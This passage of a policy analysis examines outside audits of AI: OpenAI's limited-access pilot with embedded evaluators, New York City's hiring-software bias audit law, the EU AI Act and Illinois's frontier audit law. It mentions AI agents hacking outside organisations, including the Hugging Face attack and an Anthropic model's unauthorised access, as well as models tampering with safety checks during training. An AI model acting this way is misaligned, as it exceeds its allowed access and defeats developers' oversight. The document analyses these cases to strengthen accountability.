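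Under its terms, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It also means that if an engineer reports that a monitor was off for a week, and no log records the gap, OpenAI decides whether Apollo Research can publish the report. Apollo Research may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

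These terms are more open than many confidentiality agreements, but they do not allow publication "without editorial control". The restriction on internal models also defeats much of the purpose of evaluating them.

### Who chooses the evaluators

OpenAI selected the four organisations, and Anthropic also chooses who examines it. Experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about independence. A company can benefit from the arrangement without asking for a favourable report, by inviting evaluators whose methods or manner it finds convenient.

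Payment is only one threat to the evaluators' independence. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but auditing a company that might buy it still puts Goodfire in an awkward position.

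*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies.

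The two criticisms suggest opposite biases. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, while people with friends at a company might play it down. These biases may not cancel out.

A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That is a fair answer about the investigation. But METR is now assessing OpenAI again, and evaluators can take their complaints to a committee of the same board. METR could deal with this by disclosing the relationship in its reports and keeping the investigator out of the new assessment.

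AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to the work. They have a point, since someone who has never trained a large model may not know which records to ask for. But rules on disclosure and waiting periods matter more if most qualified people have worked or socialised with the people they audit.

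The proposed alternatives also have problems. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, which would give competitors access to trade secrets. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for their clients and have fewer ties to the AI safety community, but they too depend on clients for their income. A more promising approach would be to let someone other than the developer choose from a list of accredited evaluators. OpenAI could then no longer pass over evaluators it disliked, though this would not make them neutral.

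### "One part of one model's training"

Within three weeks of the pilot's announcement, Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended. Chen also said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision still under discussion.

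Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI might have planned to start with a small part of one run and offer more later, while Apollo Research expected broad access from the start. The announcement supports Apollo Research's reading, since the access promised for the first stage covered multiple models and checkpoints. But it covered only "selected" ones, and OpenAI chooses which ones to share.

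In July, Apollo Research had recommended starting small, and suggested that a developer might share only the training data between two neighbouring checkpoints, so that both sides could develop their methods with less risk to trade secrets. Meinke seems to describe a similar arrangement.

Seeing a narrow slice of training is enough for evaluators to practise a method, but not to confirm that training gave a model no incentive to subvert its developers. Suppose that all the rewarded tampering in Larch's training happened in one tenth of the run. An evaluator who saw a different tenth would find none of it, however carefully she looked. If she picked a tenth at random, she would miss the tampering 90 per cent of the time, and if the developer picked it, she could not calculate the odds. With such access, she could refute the claim if she happened to see the tampering, but she could never confirm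 it. She would also learn nothing about the third claim, which concerns the company's use of the model after training.

Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo, which described the access as insufficient for the claims Apollo Research was supposed to assess. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the pilot's original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

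The dispute also bears on OpenAI's position on regulation. As Faisal explains, the company argues that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and that developers can keep themselves safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo Research. This argument holds only if those organisations have enough access to discover when a developer is wrong.

OpenAI and Apollo Research were still in talks in early December. If OpenAI does not widen the access, Apollo Research can still use its right to describe the limits of that access and report which of the four claims it could not assess.

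## New York City's audit law for hiring software

OpenAI admitted its outside evaluators voluntarily and could set most of the terms. By contrast, since July 2023 New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to get independent audits of some of the software they use to screen job applicants. The auditors look for racial and gender bias, not catastrophic risks, but the law is useful evidence about compulsory audits because others have measured its results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

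### What the law requires

The City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* in November 2021. It bars employers and employment agencies from using such a tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

The law applies only to software that meets two conditions. It must use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, and this output must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined the second condition narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. In slides for a *DCWP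 AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, the department gives the example of recruiters who choose ten people to interview and then let software remove those who are not a "good fit".

Whether the law applies therefore depends on how an employer uses the software as well as on the software itself. Suppose one employer bases 40 per cent of its decision on a program's score, 30 per cent on experience and 30 per cent on an interview. The law applies because the score is the largest factor. Another employer uses the same program but bases its decision half on the score and half on an interview. The score counts for more than it did at the first employer, but it does not outweigh the interview, so by the rule's wording this employer needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule the interviewer.

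The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors, so the employer can hire any who meet these conditions. Auditors normally use records of the tool's past decisions. If there are too few records, they may use test data. The department's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires only an explanation of where that data came from.

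Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the date, the source of the data and the results for each group. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. They add that the law is unclear about whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting.

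### How to read an impact ratio

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a program screens 500 men and 500 women, and passes 250 men and 150 women. The selection rates are 50 per cent and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. If the program gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the overall median. Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

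The law sets no passing score. According to the department's guide, it does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. People often compare the ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but does not prove that an employer has broken the law.

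The ratio of 0.6 means that women in the auditor's data passed this screening at 60 per cent of the men's rate, but a reader cannot tell why. The program may have penalised career breaks, or fewer of the women may have held a licence that the job requires. The reader also cannot tell whether human recruiters would have been fairer, because employers do not have to publish any figures for them. The required calculations leave out age and disability.

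Small groups can also produce low ratios by chance. If the program passed 10 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the ratio would again be 0.6, but picking 16 of those 40 people at random would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. With 500 people in each group and the same pass rates, random selection would almost never produce such a gap. One of the department's worked examples contains a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on only 12 applicants, three of whom scored above the median. If two more had scored above it, the ratio would have been 0.56.

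A high ratio can also be misleading. A program that passes 90 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women has an impact ratio of 0.89, which is above 0.8, but it rejects women twice as often as men. A published ratio also may not describe the employer's own applicants, because auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool.

Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids unreliable figures, but in the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, 20 per cent of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

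### The search for posted audits

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job applicant might. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and the employers from their pilot study. They removed businesses based far from New York, which left 511, and chose 391 at random. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

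In the study, 18 of the 391 employers (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 per cent) had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample is skewed towards professional jobs. It may also overstate how common posted audits were, because the pilot study had sought out employers that had posted one.

These figures do not mean that 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit might have:

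- used no hiring software of this kind;
- used it, but decided that the law did not apply;
- never heard of the law;
- still been looking for an auditor;
- obtained an audit and kept it private;
- posted the audit where the students did not find it.

Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, and outsiders can't tell which is true. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, so the law seems to have changed some behaviour.

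The results that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. People in the audit industry told interviewers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall short of that threshold, though the tools in the published audits may really have been that even-handed. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they could not establish why.

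Employers have a motive to hide bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a federal lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fines. The published audits are therefore poor evidence of how fair hiring software is in general.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, summarizes the report in detail, although their firm sells bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement.

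The department reviewed 32 companies, all of which had published audits and appeared on lists from Cornell or the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the posting of results.

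The Comptroller counted possible breaches, so one company could account for several. Even so, the gap between the department's count of one and the Comptroller's 17 is strong evidence that the department's checks were too shallow. The counts can't be used to estimate how many employers in the city break the law, because the sample left out every company that had published nothing.

The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

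Part of the problem was that the city gave the job to an agency poorly equipped for it. Mayuga (2025), then the agency's commissioner, told a City Council committee in June 2025 that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. She described its approach as "education-first".

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because most of the test complaints failed to reach the department.

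Wright and colleagues wrote that the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it could do so but rarely did.

### New management in 2026

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

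A bill before the City Council would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. Hoodline (2026) presents the bill as an answer to gaps in enforcing the hiring law. The council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees (*Local Law 25 of 2026*). More staff and a working portal should help, but applicants can't report software if they don't know it rejected them.

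### Which faults would carry over to safety audits

The law's most damaging fault is probably that employers decide for themselves whether it applies and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. A safety law could avoid much of this problem, because there are few frontier developers and a regulator could name them. But the problem would return if a developer could decide for itself that a new version of its model was too similar to the old one to need an audit, or that a model for internal use was exempt.

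Wright and colleagues would define the law's coverage by what the software does, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. Lawmakers could also require every large employer to file a signed statement saying whether it uses such software, so that failing to file would itself be a violation.

Relying on complaints would work even worse for AI safety. A rejected applicant at least knows about the rejection, but if a model tampers with a safety check during training, or if staff dismiss an alert, nobody outside the company is likely to find out. A regulator would need to inspect companies without waiting for a complaint, and employees who report problems would need protection.

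A safety audit law modeled on New York's would also have no passing score. Auditors of hiring software at least report the same statistic, so readers can compare tools, but safety auditors have no equivalent. If Larch, the invented coding assistant, completed 3 of 200 break-in exercises with its filters on, such a law would make its developer publish the result but allow the release either way. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio for hiring software, even an arbitrary one. Companies might then aim just above the minimum, but a failed audit could at least stop a company from using a tool.

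Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The law gives employers a standard to meet, but someone still has to discover violations.

New York's law also discourages honesty, because employers must themselves publish evidence that others could use against them. The developer of a dangerous model would have the same reason to hide a bad report. Requiring auditors to send every report directly to a regulator would make that much harder. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, tries to change the incentive. According to Cunningham and Witt, it requires notices but no audits, and lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Employers may therefore benefit from testing,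 although a court would have to distinguish serious tests from token ones.

One fault of New York's law is that it applies to employers, most of whom lease their software from vendors and can't inspect its code or training data. The city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. This fault matters less for frontier developers, who hold their models' weights and training records. It would still affect businesses that build products on another company's model, since their auditors could examine only what the developer chose to share.

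## The EU AI Act's checks before and after release

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many uses of AI, whereas New York's law covers one and requires only one kind of check. The Act combines ex-ante and ex-post audits by requiring companies to assess certain products before release, then monitor them and report serious incidents afterwards. In many cases, however, companies do the assessments themselves.

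The Act has separate rules for products and models. A "high-risk" AI system is a product whose purpose could endanger people's health, safety or rights, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model with "systemic risk" has abilities that could cause large-scale harm, whatever its customers use it for. Larch, the invented coding assistant, would fall under the rules for models, while a CV-screening product its developer built on Larch would fall under the rules for high-risk systems.

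### The dates after the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not the main rules for models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises them.

| What applies | Original date | Date now |
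|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Stand-alone systems include those used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

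A stand-alone system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it later. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 and changed only slightly afterwards may never need an assessment, while an identical tool launched in January 2028 would need one before its first sale. This gives companies a reason to launch early. Existing systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

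### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (roughly, the company that sells it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration of compliance and keeps it for ten years.

Article 43 determines who does the assessment:

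- For most stand-alone systems, including hiring software, the provider assesses its own work and no outsider takes part.
- For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the provider may do the same only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.
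- For AI in products such as medical devices, the manufacturer follows the existing procedure for that product. The 2026 amendments make clear that a product does not need an outside assessor merely because it contains high-risk AI.

Under Article 43, providers assess most hiring, education and law-enforcement systems themselves, although Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as evaluating these systems too. A company that sold the same hiring tool in New York and Paris could need an independent auditor only in New York, even though the EU's requirements are much broader than New York's, which concern only bias.

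A notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. The provider can choose any notified body, which might tempt it to look for a lenient one. To discourage this, the Act requires each notified body to tell the others when it refuses or withdraws an approval. Certificates last at most four years for stand-alone systems and five for regulated products, and the notified body can suspend them sooner.

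A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A system that continues to learn after release can change without a new assessment if the company described those changes in the original one.

The Act also guards against one of the worst faults of New York's law, which lets employers decide privately that it does not apply to them. A provider can claim an exemption for a system in the listed fields that poses little risk, but must still register it in an EU database, most of which is public. Regulators can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Journalists and competitors could search the database for doubtful claims, though they can't find unregistered systems there.

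### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must write a plan for this before release. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which could leave providers only three months to use them before the duties begin for stand-alone systems.

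Article 73 covers serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part. The latest permitted date depends on what happened:

- two days after learning of a disruption to critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law;
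- ten days after learning of a death;
- 15 days after learning of any other serious incident.

The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities. A rule like this would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI replaced the compromised system that held its agents' early messages. (US states have their own reporting rules, covered in the next section.)

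Reports normally go to a national regulator, which has seven days to take appropriate measures. Regulators can demand the provider's documents and training data. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have failed. The AI Office, part of the Commission, usually supervises instead when a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, as Larch did with its CV-screening product.

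Regulators have considerable powers, but they will often depend on the provider to notice that something has gone wrong. A rejected applicant, for example, may never learn that faulty software was responsible.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose Larch's training will take 4 × 10²⁵ operations, at 5 × 10²³ a day. It will reach the threshold on day 20 of an 80-day run. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross it, so the notification could be due before training begins.

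Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming); assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The article does not require an outsider to do any of the testing.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release. The code allows two exceptions:

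- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process.
- The company searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models is the more worrying one, because a developer has an interest in concluding that its new model is much like the last. That conclusion could be very wrong. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, an early variant rarely refused requests that earlier models had always refused. The code sets criteria for similarity and requires the company to explain its decision to the AI Office, but the company makes the initial judgement.

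The AI company must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, this can include access to the model's internal activations, its written-out reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests 20 working days would be enough for most evaluations. SecureBio had about 16 before the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI company also promises not to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train the model on their questions.

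The code is voluntary. In August 2025 its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Developers that do not sign must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission that they have another adequate way of doing so.

### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

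Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do so when a developer's documents do not show whether the developer has complied, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. An official panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert.

The Commission can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn.

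In principle, the Act solves several problems METR and Apollo Research had at OpenAI. The developer does not choose the evaluator and cannot refuse access without risking a fine. But the Commission does not have to evaluate any model, and developers do not have to delay a launch while it decides whether to do so.

By 6 December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92. It had started by requesting information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

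Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. The inquiry covers the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

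Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month. If the replies prove inadequate, an Article 92 evaluation would be a natural next step.

The companies may have a legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say this exempts the tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but it is unclear whether that describes an agent that escapes from a closed test. However, Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use.

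Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The hardest case would be an incident involving only models the company never intended to sell, like the model behind most of the July attack. If the Act's exemption covers such models, the Act could miss the risks that embedded evaluators are supposed to examine.

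Limited staffing is another problem. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July, far fewer than the UK AI Security Institute. The Commission can hire outside experts, but they are in short supply.

### From notification to an incident report

Suppose that Larch's developer has signed the code and that its model follows the timetable below, which ends with the hospital break-in described earlier.

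| Date | What the developer does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| January | Works out that Larch will pass the training threshold, and notifies the Commission | The Commission can ask questions, but starts from the developer's own figures |
| March to May | Tests Larch and assesses its risks | Outside evaluators run their own tests, unless an exception applies; nobody has to repeat the company's tests |
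| June | Sends the AI Office a report on Larch's risks and safeguards, and releases the model | The AI Office can study the report, but does not have to approve the release |
| August | Relaxes a filter for one large customer | Nobody, unless the company decides that the change requires an updated report |
| 10 September | Learns that Larch helped the intruder | The hospital and the police may investigate, but may not know which model the intruder used |
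| By 25 September | Sends the AI Office a first incident report | The AI Office can demand records and evaluate Larch |

The developer has until 25 September to report the break-in if it treats it as serious harm to property. The code gives it only two days if it concludes that the attack caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. The developer classifies the incident itself, when it has reasons to play it down.

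The biggest gap is in August. The outside evaluators tested Larch with the original filter, and nobody outside the company knows that their findings no longer apply to the version used by one of its largest customers. The code requires developers to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after release, but they would probably not test that customer's version.

Larch's CV-screening product would face even fewer outside checks before release, because the developer would assess it alone.

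### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz examined whether records of AI failures show any sign of duties like these. They began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. They kept the 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the management of AI systems in use, after removing cases such as scams, misinformation and deliberate misuse. These criteria would have excluded the hospital break-in.

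They then used automated keyword searches and the database's own labels to compare each incident with three sets of rules: the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework. For example, they counted a report that mentioned monitoring as evidence that the company had monitored its system.

The researchers found no sign of a continuous monitoring system in 90.6 per cent of the incidents. Their headline figure for Article 72 is lower, at 77.1 per cent. Based on the study's other figures, the difference of about 65 incidents seems to consist of cases where the researchers judged that they had too little evidence to decide.

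A company may have had monitoring that public reports did not mention. Journalists write about the harm and the victim, and seldom ask what the company's dashboards showed. If 47 per cent of the companies had monitoring and reports mentioned it in one in five of those cases, the study would find evidence of monitoring in 9.4 per cent of incidents, which is the figure it found. For example, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert in June 2026, but Hugging Face could not have mentioned this when it announced the attack in July, because it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Anyone who classified the incident from that announcement would have found no evidence of monitoring.

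The sample is also biased towards monitoring failures, because an incident is unlikely to reach a public database if the company notices and fixes the fault before anyone complains. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also did not compare their automated classification with experts' judgements.

The study also does not show that companies broke the AI Act. The duties in Articles 72 and 73 do not apply to stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed.

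Another of the study's results is partly circular. Companies discovered only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, and 87.5 per cent of those showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of the incidents that outsiders discovered. The researchers counted how an incident was discovered as one of the signs of compliance, so incidents found by internal monitoring were bound to score better.

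The study is most useful as a measure of what the public can see. Mumtaz and colleagues fairly argue that missing documentation weakens accountability whether or not the monitoring existed. Customers have little reason to trust a company with good monitoring more than a company with none if nobody outside can confirm the monitoring.

### Self-assessment and cost

The Act relies heavily on companies to judge themselves. A provider of hiring software, for example, decides whether its product is high-risk, assesses it, monitors it and decides when an incident is serious enough to report. Mumtaz and colleagues question whether companies will reliably find and report the harms they cause, because outsiders discovered 95 per cent of the incidents in their sample. That figure is probably too high because the sample is biased, but the researchers have good reason to want a larger role for independent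 auditors.

Defenders of the Act reply that the provider takes legal responsibility for its declaration, and that regulators can later compare it with the provider's documents and data. They add that there may be too few notified bodies to assess every high-risk system. They also note that if self-assessment works badly, the Commission can extend outside assessment to more stand-alone systems, after considering whether notified bodies have the capacity.

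Self-assessment can work if companies expect inspections. New York's law has achieved little without that expectation, even though it requires an independent auditor. The number and skill of the inspectors enforcing the Act may therefore matter as much as the number of notified bodies.

The opposite criticism is that the Act costs too much to follow. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) acknowledges that the burden was "heavier than expected" and attributes this to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national systems for assessment. Without standards, companies have to guess what counts as a sufficient risk assessment, and may pay consultants for work they later have to repeat. The Omnibus also simplifies paperwork and lowers the caps on fines for companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited revenue or assets.

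The delay was a reasonable response to the missing standards, but it means companies can sell new hiring and education systems in the EU without the assessment for 16 more months, and many of those systems will remain exempt afterwards. A shorter delay, or a firm date by which older systems had to comply, would have left fewer systems unassessed.

The cost argument is much weaker for frontier models. Few developers build them, and those that do already spend heavily on testing. An outside evaluation would cost them little compared with training a model, although a delayed launch could cost much more.

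When the AI Office supervises a product that a company built on its own model, such as Larch's CV-screening tool, it can now also charge the company the full cost of its work on any violation. That money could help pay for more inspectors, but the office can collect it only after its existing inspectors have found a violation.

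## Audit laws for frontier developers in Illinois and California

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to use outside evaluators, but signing it is voluntary. On 6 July 2026 Illinois made yearly independent audits compulsory for large frontier developers. This went further than existing laws in California and New York, which covered safety disclosures and incident reports (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In September California passed two laws about auditors, though neither requires a developer to hire one. A bill before Congress would require stronger checks nationwide and override much of the state legislation.

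### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) received votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The audit duty applies to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California and New York.

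The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Training Larch, the invented coding assistant, took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below this one. Suppose its developer now earns $600 million a year and trains a successor, Larch 2, with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

From 1 January 2027, the company must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed. New York City's hiring law has no such list. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the conditions, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

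### What the auditor checks

Most of the audit concerns the company's "frontier AI framework", its written procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

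The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to serious incidents. It must also cover the company's own use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company must send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use. These duties apply even to models that a company never releases, such as the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

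The auditor checks whether the company has met these requirements, along with the rules on public reports and truthful statements. The auditor's report must contain:

- a judgement on whether the company has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority;
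- the methods used, the kinds of information reviewed, the audit staff and any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different part of the Act, so the audit does not have to cover it. An auditor would check that Larch 2's developer had a procedure for recognising serious incidents and followed it, but would not have to check whether it reported them to the state on time. Checking both would be sensible, since the auditor will already be reading the incident records.

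### Independence, access and publication

The Act gives the auditor useful rights, with some gaps.

| | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result | The company chooses and pays the auditor, who may take a job there soon afterwards |
| **Competence** | The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety | Auditors need no licence |
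| **Access** | The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | The Act does not mention running the model or interviewing staff. The company may restrict note-taking and require work on its premises |
| **Retention** | The company keeps the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years | The auditor has no matching duty to keep working papers |
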